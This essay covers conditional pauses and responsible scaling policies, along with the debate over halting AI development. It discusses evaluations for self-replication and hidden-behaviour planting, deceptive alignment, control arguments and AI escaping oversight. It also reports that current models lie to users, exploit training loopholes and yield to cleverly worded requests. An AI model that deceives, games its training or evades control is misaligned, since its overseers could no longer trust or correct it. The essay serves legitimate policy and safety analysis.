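# Conditional Pauses, Responsible Scaling Policies and the Case for a Halt to AI Development

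## What conditional pauses and responsible scaling policies are

A conditional pause is a commitment by an AI developer to stop building more capable systems if a specified dangerous ability appears before specified safeguards are in place, and to resume once they are. Companies that make this commitment usually put it in a responsible scaling policy (RSP), a published document that sets out the safeguards required at each level of model ability. Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, published the first RSP in September 2023. Pessimists about alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend) object that such a commitment is no substitute for a halt. Defenders of conditional pauses think they are worth having and easier to achieve than an immediate halt.

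A halt is a stop to the development of more capable AI that starts now and has no preset condition for resuming. Evidence could end a halt or start a conditional pause, but the two differ in what happens while the evidence is missing or in dispute. Under a halt, developers stay stopped until someone shows that continuing is safe, whereas under a conditional pause they continue until someone shows that it is dangerous. If testers spend a month on a new model and still cannot tell whether it would help an amateur make a pathogen, a company with a conditional pause may go on to train the next model, unless its policy counts that kind of doubt as a warning sign. Under a halt, no company would be training one.

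Conditional rules can differ in how much doubt about safety is enough to stop development, and a strict one can come close to a halt's default of not building until safety is shown. In November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. They want developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). This requirement puts the burden of proof on the developer, as a halt does, but a developer that met the standard could go on building. Other names for RSPs make the condition clearer than "responsible" does. *RSPs are pauses done right* describes the central idea as "evaluation-gated scaling", and *On Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*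 suggests "Conditional Pause Commitments" as a replacement name.

### METR's template

The general form comes from *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. In September 2023 METR was still ARC Evals, part of the Alignment Research Center, and it became METR that December. *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* came out a week after Anthropic's policy took effect, but Anthropic had drawn on METR's unfinished framework and advice.

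METR asks a developer to settle five things:

- Limits: which observations would indicate that further scaling is unsafe, or "strongly might be".
- Protections: which of the developer's present measures are necessary to contain catastrophic risk.
- Evaluation: how the developer will promptly catch early signs that a model is nearing a limit.
- Response: whether the developer will pause capability improvements if a model passes a limit and protections cannot catch up quickly, and how it will handle any dangerous model it already has.
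- Accountability: how outsiders can verify that the developer is keeping its commitments and criticise them, and what prevents rushed or opaque changes to the policy.

Most later policies define the limits as capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of capability, such as the ability to give real help in making a biological weapon, at which a policy requires stronger security, deployment and alignment measures, known as safeguards.

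Different safeguards govern different activities, as METR's bioweapons example shows. A developer whose model could help build a bioweapon must not deploy it, even to its own staff, unless it can keep users from getting that help. The developer also needs security strong enough to keep anyone from stealing the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. If it lacks that security, it must protect the weights as best it can and build no more models that could help build bioweapons until its security improves.

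METR thought that adequate protection against an AI that could cause human extinction, or that could hasten such an AI by automating AI research, might require major advances in basic science. An RSP might then commit the developer to an indefinite pause. At this level of danger, the template comes close to a halt, though one that begins later. METR did not offer the template as a replacement for government action, and expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient. It edited the text in October 2023 after readers worried that it would seem to present conditional pauses as a good substitute for an immediate pause, even if the world could reliably achieve one.

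### One rule, worked through

Anthropic (2023) organised its first policy around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), numbered tiers of safeguards loosely modelled on the American biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. ASL-1 covered models with no catastrophic potential, such as a chess program. Anthropic placed its own Claude 2 at ASL-2, the level for models with early signs of dangerous ability. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to replicate on its own. Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean harm on the order of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

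The replication rule is easier to follow than the bioweapons rule because it came with a numerical test, while Anthropic was still developing the bioweapons tests with outside experts. The rule concerned a model's ability to gather resources, find its way around computer systems and keep itself running without human help. The test was a set of simpler tasks, each of which a human expert could complete in roughly two to eight hours. Anthropic listed five as placeholders, including writing a worm that spreads to undefended machines and planting a hidden behaviour in an open-source language model. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten tries, and it crossed the threshold if it passed half the tasks, or three of the five. Because the test measured ability rather than willingness, the testers were to train the model to be as helpful as possible, so that a refusal would not hide what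 it could do.

Anthropic promised to run its tests every three months, and also after every fourfold rise in "effective compute", roughly the computing power that a training run would have needed without any improvement in methods. It aimed to set the warning threshold so that a model reaching it would still need six times as much effective compute to become dangerous, though this margin depends on an accurate estimate of where the danger begins. If a model crossed the threshold just after passing a test, its effective compute could grow fourfold by the next test, and it would still need 1.5 times as much to become dangerous.

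Anthropic had to have some of the ASL-3 safeguards ready before it trained an ASL-3 model. Security had to be good enough that criminals and other non-state attackers would be unlikely to steal the weights, and that even a state could not steal them without significant expense. Anthropic also had to restrict knowledge of its training techniques to those who needed it, and to define ASL-4 and the tests for it. The list focused on security because Anthropic did not expect an ASL-3 model to escape by itself. It was mainly worried that someone would steal the model and misuse it, and saw a smaller risk that later improvements would let a stolen copy survive on its own.

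The company needed further safeguards before anyone inside or outside it could use the model. World-class experts had to spend dozens of hours on each topic attacking the deployed system without extracting anything that would significantly help cause a catastrophe. Automated systems also had to monitor for misuse.

If a model crossed the threshold before the security measures were ready, Anthropic was to pause training and find out how dangerous the model was. If it concluded that the test had been too cautious, it would write new tests, update the policy and resume training. If the model was close to ASL-3, training would stay paused until the required measures were in place. If the model had already passed ASL-3, the company would lock down the weights at once and its leadership would decide whether to delete them. Anthropic also committed to managing its finances so that it could afford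 a pause. A company that had its safeguards ready in time would never need to pause, so the rule gives companies a reason to work on security early.

### The escape clause

METR saw that such a rule could backfire, since careful developers might slow down while careless ones raced ahead. It therefore suggested an escape clause that lets a company continue past its own limits if rivals do not observe similar ones. In METR's version, as edited in October 2023, the company must believe that the risk from others' continued scaling is unacceptably high and must have exhausted other ways of preventing that risk, including intensive advocacy for regulation. In some scenarios, it may then continue while working with governments on immediate limits that would bind all developers, including itself.

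METR says a company that uses the clause should tell its employees, its board and state authorities that it is doing so and that its scaling is "no longer safe". It should make clear that the catastrophic risk is immediate and that its own systems are part of it. Few companies would want to say this, which gives them a reason to get their safeguards ready. METR does not include the general public in its list of people to tell.

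Anthropic's first policy had a narrower exception and no such admission. The company could envisage loosening its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a rogue state was scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help prevent it. It would consult governments first and make its case in public as far as possible. The second version, of October 2024, made the exception much broader, as Williams and Freund show in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic might now lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent measures, so the pause depended on competitors' actions as well as test results.

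### How the frameworks spread

The British government took up the idea within weeks. Before the AI safety summit it hosted in 2023, it asked leading companies for their policies in nine areas, including "responsible capability scaling". The government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) lists replies from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In its reply, *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic called the commitment to pause perhaps the most notable aspect of its policy.

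In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. They agreed to publish frameworks with risk thresholds and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

Twelve companies had published a framework by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft) stated conditions for halting both development and deployment. Magic and NVIDIA stated conditions for halting development only, and Naver, Amazon and xAI for halting deployment only. Cohere stated no conditions for halting either. Some frameworks are therefore not full conditional pauses, because a company that only withholds a model from customers can keep training its successor. METR's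 index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, listed six signatories that had not yet published a framework, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI.

That count predates a year of revisions. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). In July the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credited Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI with fuller frameworks but found that these had "weak teeth", with some lacking numerical thresholds or truly independent audits. By August OpenAI was rewriting its framework, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. By November OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move to the next stage of development, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

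### Who the pessimists are

Pessimists judge current alignment methods inadequate and expect catastrophe if developers keep building more capable AI. The best known are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They worry about more than misuse. Developers can train a model until it behaves well in every test, but that may reveal little about what it would do once it could escape their control, and by then it might be too late to correct the mistake. The reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's index hold a similar view. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), they judged the companies' measures inadequate to keep a sufficiently capable system under human control. The institute has long pressed for aggressive action on AI risk and several of the reviewers share its concerns, so their verdict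 is hardly neutral. But Anthropic conceded part of the point in its first scaling policy, writing that affirmative evidence of a model's safety was "generally not possible today". Many critics of scaling policies are not pessimists and just want stricter policies.

### What has to hold

A conditional pause can prevent a catastrophe only if four things happen: the test detects the danger, it does so in time, the developer stops, and the developer does not resume until it has dealt with the danger.

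Anthropic and METR, which developed the first policies, both had doubts about detection. Anthropic acknowledged that nobody could put an upper bound on what a model can do, and METR acknowledged that reliable warnings without constant false alarms might not be possible. Whether a pause comes in time depends on whether the danger lies beyond the safety margin and whether testers draw out a model's full ability before someone else does.

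Under Anthropic's first responsible scaling policy, Anthropic itself decided whether to pause. Its own staff interpreted the evaluation results, and no outside body could order a pause. It is even harder to guarantee that a pause would last, because the company also wrote the standard for resuming and could amend it with its board's approval. Even a company that followed its policy exactly would resume once it had met the written safeguards. If those safeguards covered only theft and misuse, it could resume with a model that was secure against both but still liable to act against its developers.

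## The case for conditional pauses

Evan Hubinger, Holden Karnofsky and Paul Christiano, who argued for conditional pauses in 2023, shared much of the pessimists' fear and differed from them mainly over what to ask for. All three thought that AI could end in catastrophe and that nobody yet knew how to make a very capable model safe. Karnofsky put the chance of a world run by misaligned AI, or something similarly bad, at 10 to 90 per cent if advanced systems arrived soon and development stayed roughly on its current course.

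All three also had ties to Anthropic. Hubinger was a research scientist there and had helped to draft its policy, as he disclosed at the top of *RSPs are pauses done right*. He had previously spent three years at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work. Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, was married to Anthropic's president and through her had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. Christiano had founded the Alignment Research Center, which housed the team behind METR's template. He was also one of the first five trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect and remove some of the company's directors and was due to choose a majority within four years. The trustees are "financially disinterested", according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, so Christiano stood to gain no money from the company's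 success. But a rule that let Anthropic keep building suited the company better than a halt would have, and readers in 2023 had reason to keep that in mind.

### From company promises to a test of understanding

Hubinger built his plan on a distinction between two kinds of test. A capability evaluation tests whether a model could do something if it tried, such as copy itself to other machines. A safety evaluation tests when, if ever, a model would try to do something, such as talk people out of shutting it down. In *RSPs are pauses done right* he argued that developers could already run capability evaluations reliably, provided they trained the model further on the task and engineered the tests with care, but that nobody could yet run reliable safety evaluations. Capability evaluations would therefore be enough while models were too weak to take over even if they tried, and developers would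 need something better after that.

His path from there has five steps:

1. Companies promise to stop scaling when their models reach stated capabilities, and to resume only when they meet stated targets for safety, alignment and security. They say openly in their policies that nobody knows which test could clear a model that might be capable of taking over.
2. Governments see companies running this system and turn it into binding law.
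3. Before anyone has to fill the gap in the rules, researchers learn how to test whether developers understand a model well enough to rule out deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training only because doing so serves some other aim.
4. Governments make that test compulsory for any model that might be able to take over.
5. Companies that reach such models either pass the test or stay stopped until they can.

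To pass, a company would have to make great progress in mechanistic interpretability, the effort to understand the computations inside a neural network. A company that failed would have a strong reason to move people and money from scaling to interpretability. Hubinger's final gate addresses the worry that a company might protect a model against theft and misuse, then carry on with it even though it would act against its developers.

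Hubinger offered the path as one way things could go well, and did not predict that it would happen by default. The plan depends most on the third step. When a critic questioned that step in the comments on *RSPs are pauses done right*, he replied that nobody had a convincing account of how to reach that level of understanding, and that every hopeful story about AI had to assume a solution to some unsolved problem. That is fair, and under the plan companies stay stopped if the science does not arrive. But this fallback only works if the second step has already succeeded. Without a law, a company whose policy does not yet specify a test can decide for itself what the test will be.

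Hubinger therefore urged advocates to get as many companies as possible to publish policies, and to check that each policy contains proper capability evaluations, some assurance that the company will run them thoroughly (such as an outside auditor), and an explicit placeholder for the missing safety test. They should then get governments to impose the same rules on every company, preferably in a stronger form. He was especially worried that governments might not make that test of understanding compulsory once it existed, although he did not think the idea would be hard to sell.

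David Krueger objected to the claim about capability evaluations because people keep finding new ways to get more out of a model. A model connected to other software may also do far more than tests of the model alone would suggest. Hubinger conceded in the comments on *RSPs are pauses done right* that he had probably put the claim too strongly. He still thought the problem manageable, partly because such techniques had so far added little compared with scaling. His better answer was that a policy could allow for the problem. For example, once a model became good at correcting its own errors, the company could restrict it to the exact set-ups that testers had evaluated.

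### Why ask for a policy instead of a pause

Hubinger welcomed the campaign for a pause because it built public support for regulation. But he complained that the campaigners had no definite policy for a company or government to adopt, whereas either could "enact an RSP". The best-known proposal, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Hubinger claimed in *RSPs are pauses done right* that nobody liked that proposal or was campaigning for it. Greg Colbourn, a commenter, found this "quite enraging" and replied that the demand was simply to stop building bigger AIs and settle the details of restarting later. As an instruction to a company, that is about as clear as any scaling policy, but it doesn't specify how long the stop would last or who would end it.

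Another advantage of a scaling policy is its obvious link to harm. Its limits apply only when a model can do something dangerous, so an advocate can point to the danger. Hubinger thought such limits would meet less opposition. People who doubt that current methods will ever produce human-level AI lose nothing by agreeing to them, because if they are right, the limits will never apply. For people who favor open models, developers can still publish models openly below a threshold. Hubinger wanted a lower threshold for open models because they are easier to misuse.

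He even thought it mattered little which dangerous abilities testers measured, because most of them should rise together. Testers could choose the ones that officials found most alarming and check from time to time that these still rose with the others. One reader doubted that they would for long, because companies that had to pass the tests would train their models to suppress the specific abilities being measured. Testers could then no longer use those abilities to estimate the rest.

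Hubinger expected companies and governments to be much more willing to promise a pause at some future level of capability than to stop today, because a company that stops today gives up income it can already count on, while the promise gives up income that may never come. He therefore wanted the promises made early. But once a model reaches the threshold, pausing means giving up present income. The company then has as much reason to avoid a pause as it would have had at the start, so the plan needs binding law by that point.

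Hubinger's last political argument was that small victories bring larger ones. He cited research showing that American presidents tend to gain influence when they get a bill through Congress, rather than use it up. Similarly, he argued, safety advocates who won a modest policy with acknowledged gaps would be better placed to win a strict one. He added that regulation has often grown out of voluntary commitments. If 80 per cent of an industry has accepted a standard and the other 20 per cent is moving ahead without it, a government can easily see what to do. When he wrote in October 2023, only Anthropic had a policy, although he had heard encouraging signs from other companies. By early 2025, a reviewer of *RSPs are pauses done right* saw no likely path to the 80 per cent in the time available. The reviewer thought that "pauses done right" might roughly describe scaling policies imposed through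 international regulation, but not voluntary ones. Hubinger replied that government action had always been the second step of his plan.

### A rule for people who disagree about the risk

Karnofsky argued for scaling policies even though he would have preferred something far stricter. If it had been up to him, the world would have paused in 2023. Governments everywhere would have enforced a stop to general improvements in AI beyond the best existing systems, to production of the chips most useful for large training runs, and to research on algorithms that would contribute significantly to such improvements. This goes well beyond the Future of Life Institute's letter, which concerned only training. The pause would have ended once it was clear how to go some way further with negligible risk of catastrophe, and resumed before anyone went past that point. Karnofsky thought the world might need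 to spend decades alternating between pauses and small steps forward.

He had not always held this view. By 2023, he thought researchers could already learn a great deal from existing models, and that it was hard to rule out that a modest increase in scale would produce a dangerous one. Security was also poor and would take years to fix. If someone stole a harmless model, people might later find ways to make it dangerous without training a new one. Training even slightly larger models therefore added to the risk.

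He held back from campaigning for this pause because he feared getting only part of it. If only some countries paused, researchers might move to the others. If governments banned large training runs but left chips and algorithms alone, progress could be extraordinarily fast once the ban ended, and the international race more intense. If the rules were full of loopholes, only the developers who worried about the risks would stop.

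He was unsure how bad these outcomes would be. He thought an American law against training runs larger than any so far would probably be good, even if enforcement was weak at first and other countries had not joined, because it would show the world how seriously the United States took the threat. He thought a pause by executive order would be bad if enforcement was patchy and the next administration was likely to reverse it. He had little confidence in either judgement, and believed at least someone should be campaigning for an immediate pause.

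A conditional pause appealed to Karnofsky because people could support it without sharing his estimate of the risk. He had three groups in mind. The first thinks the dangers are far off or ridiculous. The second thinks they are real but expects safety work to keep up, and sees further scaling as helpful because alignment research goes better with more capable models. The third thinks the dangers are real but fairly small, and cares more about keeping the United States ahead of its rivals. None of these groups would support an immediate pause, but Karnofsky thought they should all accept a rule to stop under certain conditions.

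The appeal of a conditional pause is easy to see for sceptics, who expect the dangerous capability never to appear, and for optimists, who expect the safeguards to be ready when it does. It is harder to see for people mainly concerned with the American lead, because a rule that stopped American companies could end that lead. An escape clause like METR's would reassure them, but only by making the pause less certain.

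Karnofsky thought the valuable step was to get the coalition to agree that the world should prepare for a pause. Members who accepted one set of conditions for pausing could still argue that other conditions would justify it too, and the coalition could revise the conditions later. He also doubted that anyone could design the best regulation at the first attempt. Companies could try out rough versions and learn from the failures while governments were still deciding what to do.

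He took seriously the objection that governments might treat company policies as sufficient. He thought regulation was necessary and should almost certainly be stricter than anything companies chose for themselves. But he argued that politicians willing to go well beyond what companies wanted would treat the industry's rules as a minimum, and that if politicians were not willing, having conditional pauses in those rules would be a great benefit. This argument leaves out the possibility that the policies themselves make politicians less willing to act.

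In a later exchange, Karnofsky granted that an improvement on the status quo could do harm in this way, but he still disliked opposing a useful measure because people might mistake it for enough. He preferred to accept the measure and keep arguing that it was insufficient, partly because people agree much more readily that a measure improves on the status quo than that it beats the best achievable alternative.

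### How much risk a good policy might remove

Christiano thought that a very good scaling policy, implemented effectively, could reduce the risk of catastrophe perhaps tenfold. He reasoned that strong signs of dangerous capability would probably appear before anything catastrophic happened, and that realistic safeguard requirements would then lead developers either to manage the danger or to pause because their safeguards were obviously inadequate. He put the chance that Anthropic's ASL-3 threshold would trigger before an irreversible catastrophe at well over 90 per cent.

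A reader found the tenfold figure "wild". The reader argued that even nearly perfect tests would probably lead to a pause of a few years at most, which would not make that much difference. For comparison, the reader expected a strong international treaty to cut the risk from about 60 per cent to about 50. Christiano replied that he had been assuming international coordination to regulate AI. Countries that joined could impose export controls on those that refused, and the rules would cover every model with hazardous abilities, including openly released ones. The tests could misclassify some models, but they had to identify unsafe models as unsafe more than 90 per cent of the time.

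The figure depends heavily on these assumptions. If the rules catch 90 per cent of the dangerous cases and developers and governments deal successfully with all of them, a tenth of the risk remains, which is the tenfold reduction. If they deal successfully with only half of the cases caught, the rules prevent 45 per cent of the catastrophes and 55 per cent of the risk remains, so the reduction is less than twofold. Christiano acknowledged that his figure reflected the chance of getting good evidence in time and assumed a very good response. He thought most of the danger lay in the response, because managing the risks seemed extremely difficult even after they had appeared.

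The two also disagreed about how hard alignment is. The reader suspected that it was either easy enough to solve with ordinary effort or so hard that even much more effort would make little difference. Christiano thought that a world that had stopped a ten-trillion-dollar industry over safety would put perhaps a thousand times as much effort into the problem as a careless one. He thought that if alignment still proved extremely difficult, very good policies would in effect require a much longer pause, and that with a good enough understanding of the risk, the world had perhaps a 50 per cent chance of holding off for many years. The reader became more optimistic about what strong regulation could achieve, but still estimated that it would reduce risk only about 1.25-fold.

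Christiano's figure is therefore weak evidence of what companies could achieve by themselves. He did not think voluntary policies could replace law, because some companies would not adopt them, oversight would be inadequate, and the public should demand more safety than developers would choose to provide. He thought the risk was large enough that a competent government would regulate at once. It might require better safeguards before anyone trained a larger model, or limit how fast the computing power behind the leading models could grow. He wanted companies to adopt policies in the meantime because he expected this to make regulation easier, by giving officials existing practices to build on and by lending legitimacy to the idea that AI might need serious precautions. He wrote that he would have had "significant reservations" if he had thought the policies would make regulation harder.

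He acknowledged that even a tenfold reduction might leave a large risk, and he thought it reasonable to complain that a private company with a 1 per cent chance of causing human extinction was not being "responsible". Someone more pessimistic, he added, could believe that the chance of global catastrophe would exceed 10 per cent even if every developer adopted a very good policy. He therefore doubted that "responsible scaling policy" was the right name. He praised Anthropic's policy as a significant step but wanted better tests, outside audits and effective independent oversight of any changes to it.

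Christiano thought a lasting, global and well-enforced pause that also covered computing hardware would reduce the risk further than a conditional pause would. He did not want it to be the only option, because it would be costly and politically difficult. He was less sure about a pause on large training runs in the West alone. Chip production would continue, so developers could catch up faster once the pause ended, and some of the work might move to countries with weaker rules. In 2023 he thought the risk was low enough for companies to continue if they had a sufficiently good plan to detect and respond to danger. If safeguards did not improve, he thought a pause would eventually be necessary.

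### The resumption-condition dilemma

Hubinger ended *RSPs are pauses done right* by challenging people who were campaigning for a pause. He argued that anyone with a condition in mind for ending the pause should campaign to get it written into scaling policies, and that anyone without one wanted a stop rather than a pause. He sympathised with people who wanted a stop but did not think it "(yet) realistic" because, as he had already argued, it would sacrifice too much present value, had no clear tie to a visible risk and offered no early wins. He thought even someone who wanted a permanent stop would do best to work for scaling policies with thresholds that were practically impossible to meet.

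Several critics replied that they did have a condition for resuming development. One wanted scientists to have a much clearer idea of how to build human-level AI without a large risk of extinction. This critic said that nobody could yet turn that into a benchmark, so a pause had to remain somewhat vague. Another proposed waiting for a worldwide expert consensus on safety or a global democratic mandate. Hubinger called this basically unachievable. He did not trust the median voter to judge whether further scaling was safe, and said he preferred rigorous technical standards.

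But he had no such standard for the models that worried everyone most. He left the standard for his final gate to future researchers, so he too was waiting for science that did not exist. In the comments on *RSPs are pauses done right*, he argued that any measure of understanding written in 2023 would be "easily game-able". That is a good reason to leave the standard open, and it applies equally to a pause advocate who does so.

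One commenter on *RSPs are pauses done right* thought that asking for concrete conditions too early could do harm, because people under pressure to produce a measurable standard tend to measure whatever they can. The commenter's example was neuroscientists who study attention by recording reaction times and brain activity while they change the number of green blocks on a screen. They publish such experiments every year, yet many privately admit that they have no idea what attention is. A long list of passed safety tests might likewise persuade both the public and researchers that researchers understood AI systems far better than they did. Hubinger thought parts of the criticism were unfair, but he replied that the warning was consistent with his proposal. He wanted to use concrete tests only where they worked, and to be explicit about where they did not.

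Joe Collman proposed that, until the standard existed, policies should state their conditions in general terms and set extremely cautious limits, which a company could relax only after outside reviewers had accepted a compelling argument. Anthropic had explained that it left its higher safety levels undefined because early definitions would not last. Collman disputed this in the comments on *RSPs are pauses done right*, where he argued that lasting measures were easy to write unless they also had to allow scaling to continue. In his view, if companies would accept only conditions they already expected to meet, that would show that scaling policies were a way to avoid pausing.

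In the comments on *RSPs are pauses done right*, the user aaguirre objected to the word "until", arguing that nobody should presume a pause would be temporary, because there might be no way to make the next generation of systems safe. A company that pauses until it is satisfied also still faces the competition that made it race, so it has an incentive to be satisfied quickly. He wanted developers to stay paused unless they could show an outside body that scaling was safe. He said the Future of Life Institute's letter had asked for this.

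These replies answer the first half of Hubinger's challenge. Pause advocates do need to say how a pause would end, and "when independent experts are satisfied" does so, even though it relies on judgement rather than a test score. Hubinger could fairly respond that a scaling policy, or a law based on one, could include the same condition. A defender of the six-month pause accepted that a fully worked-out condition for ending it might well resemble a scaling policy, but he still wanted a moratorium until the world had agreed on such policies.

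Hubinger's two options leave out the question of when a pause begins. For someone who thinks development is already too dangerous, no condition for resuming, however strict, helps until a test result requires companies to stop. Even Karnofsky, one of the leading defenders of scaling policies, preferred a pause that fit neither option, because it would have started immediately and ended once a condition was met.

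Hubinger could reply that advocates are free to ask for a very low threshold. Another defender of conditional pauses argued that the usual call for an immediate pause amounts to a rule that treats anything more powerful than GPT-4 as plausibly very dangerous. On this view, both camps propose the same kind of rule and disagree about where to set the threshold. But a threshold that low would lose most of the advantages that Hubinger claimed for scaling policies. It would cost companies money immediately, it would take effect before anyone had demonstrated a dangerous capability, and the sceptics in Karnofsky's coalition would have no reason to sign. Pause advocates who took Hubinger's advice would therefore face much the same political fight as they would in calling for an immediate pause.

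The second half of the challenge, that a stop was not yet realistic, is a political forecast. One commenter on *RSPs are pauses done right* pointed out that the more often groups such as Anthropic and the Alignment Research Center called a moratorium unrealistic, the less realistic it would become. Karnofsky had a similar concern about his own influence. He published his preference for an immediate pause partly so that nobody would think he opposed one because he wasn't campaigning for it.

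## The case for a halt instead

Just before the British government's AI safety summit in 2023, Nate Soares wrote that no company could scale up frontier AI responsibly, because every technical step towards AI smarter than humans carried an unacceptable risk. His *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reviewed the safety policies that six companies had sent to the government. He gave all six an F, ranking Anthropic's best and Meta's worst.

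His main complaint was that the companies would keep scaling by default, and that even the most conscientious offered only vague conditions for stopping. He would have been much less worried if they had promised not to scale unless they really needed to, and had listed the signs that would show such a need, though he did not name any himself. Under this rule, a company would have to show that it had a reason to build its next model, as well as that the model was safe.

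When another critic of Anthropic's policy made the same charge of vagueness, Hubinger replied that the conditions for pausing were "very clear", although he agreed that they and their attached safeguards were insufficient to prevent an existential catastrophe. Hubinger and Soares were each partly right. Anthropic had written a specific rule for ASL-3 but had not yet defined ASL-4, and Soares was worried about models well beyond ASL-3.

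Soares thought it was good for companies to start naming conditions under which they would pause, as a first step towards not advancing at all. He thought capability tests were harmless at worst, and at best might show sooner that a shutdown was necessary and slow the race a little in the meantime. But he disliked the plan for using the results. The government had asked companies how they would identify and address emerging risks, which sounded to Soares like watching for bad behaviour, fixing it and carrying on. He expected anyone who looked closely to conclude that current methods could not scale safely to superintelligence, in which case the right response might be to abandon the whole line of development.

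Soares also asked what would happen if the tests worked and the leading companies found that they could not proceed safely, with small research groups not far behind. The leaders might stop, but the small groups would soon reach the same danger. He expected the dangers to be hard to fix, perhaps until long after the technology had become cheap and widely available, and he had not seen anyone else discuss a plan for that case.

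His priorities for governments were therefore to limit computing power and AI capabilities, bring AI chips together where officials could monitor them, and stop the development of better chips indefinitely. He also wanted a well-developed plan for what to do at the brink, and independent actuaries to estimate the risk each company was imposing on the public.

He left alignment research off the list because he doubted that companies or regulators could tell whether it was making progress. He had similar doubts about rules like Hubinger's final gate, which would require companies to demonstrate a thorough understanding of a model before scaling further. He thought regulators would struggle to implement such a rule, and he did not want it if it got in the way of a full and lasting halt.

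### Why the safeguards may never be ready

Soares's position rests on an argument about what a conditional pause would be waiting for:

1. Nobody knows how to make an AI system much smarter than humans safe.
2. A conditional pause on such a system should end only when the developer has safeguards that make it safe.
3. Until the science changes, no developer can have those safeguards.
4. A company that applies the condition honestly therefore stays stopped, and a company that resumes has accepted safeguards that are not good enough.

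In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argued that humanity would die out if anyone built a superintelligence (an AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) with anything like current techniques and understanding. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and two colleagues on MIRI's technical governance team, starts from the book's thesis but argues only that developers are not on track to solve alignment in time and that success is "far from guaranteed".

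Their evidence is that developers have failed at much easier problems. Users can still get around a model's restrictions with cleverly written requests. Models exploit loopholes in the tasks they train on and lie to their users, despite developers' efforts to prevent it. Scher and colleagues expect much harder problems to appear only once systems are so capable that humanity could not recover from a failure. These failures so far are good evidence that developers cannot yet control their models reliably, but weaker evidence that they will not learn to in time, which depends on how fast alignment research and capabilities each advance.

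Defenders such as Hubinger accept a good deal of this, but one reply is that developers may not need to align a system to use it safely. In the comments on *RSPs are pauses done right*, a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote that a developer can argue a system is safe by showing either that it would never try to do harm or that it could not do much harm if it tried. The researcher did not expect anyone to manage the first soon, but thought the second, called a control argument, was much closer.

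The researcher thought that control measures could support "barely acceptable" safety arguments for roughly human-level AI, with a 1 to 5 per cent chance of doom per year. Developers could meanwhile use that AI to speed up software-based research, including alignment research, more than thirtyfold. If this is right, a company could have adequate safeguards for human-level AI and use that AI to help find safeguards for smarter systems.

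This trade-off gets worse the longer the dangerous period lasts. Over ten years, a risk of 1 per cent a year adds up to about 10 per cent, and a risk of 5 per cent a year adds up to about 40 per cent. But the period might be short, because a thirtyfold speed-up would fit thirty years of research into one.

Scher and colleagues think a plan to automate alignment research might work if companies were much more cautious than they are now, but they call it an irresponsible gamble. The first human-level systems might be too weak to solve the problem quickly, and stronger ones would be more dangerous to build. The early systems might also be neither aligned nor controllable. Soares's doubt about alignment research also applies here, because people who cannot judge human progress on alignment may be no better at judging an AI's solution. The two sides disagree about whether AI becomes useful for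 alignment research before it becomes too dangerous to use, and whether anyone could check its work, but neither has shown that it is right.

The argument also applies only to very capable models. Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards dealt mainly with theft and misuse, and a company can improve its security without knowing how to align a superintelligence. At that level, a company could honestly meet the conditions for ending a pause. ASL-4 would be harder to meet. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), by Christiano, noted that Anthropic's preliminary guidance for ASL-4 called for an affirmative case for safety, which would "require novel science", and for security against determined states, which he expected to be extremely difficult. A policy can therefore contain an ordinary pause at one level and something close to an indefinite stop at the next. The ordinary pause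 would not reassure Soares much, because he doubted that measures against misuse offered much defence against existential risks.

### Whether an impossible threshold amounts to a halt

Hubinger advised people who wanted a full stop to press for scaling policies with thresholds that are practically impossible to meet. If an honest conditional pause turns into a halt, pessimists would seem to get what they want from such a policy.

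But an impossible threshold in one company's policy stops only that company. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. They expect the next developer would take perhaps a couple of years to catch up if the United States and China paused together but did not enforce the pause elsewhere. These are rough guesses, and the order of the race can change, but they make it harder to avoid Soares's question about what happens after the leaders stop.

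Progress would also continue outside the paused training runs. According to Scher and colleagues, the computation needed to train an AI to a given level falls to about a third each year as methods improve. At that rate, after three years a developer would need only about a twenty-seventh as much computation to build the model the careful company had declined to build.

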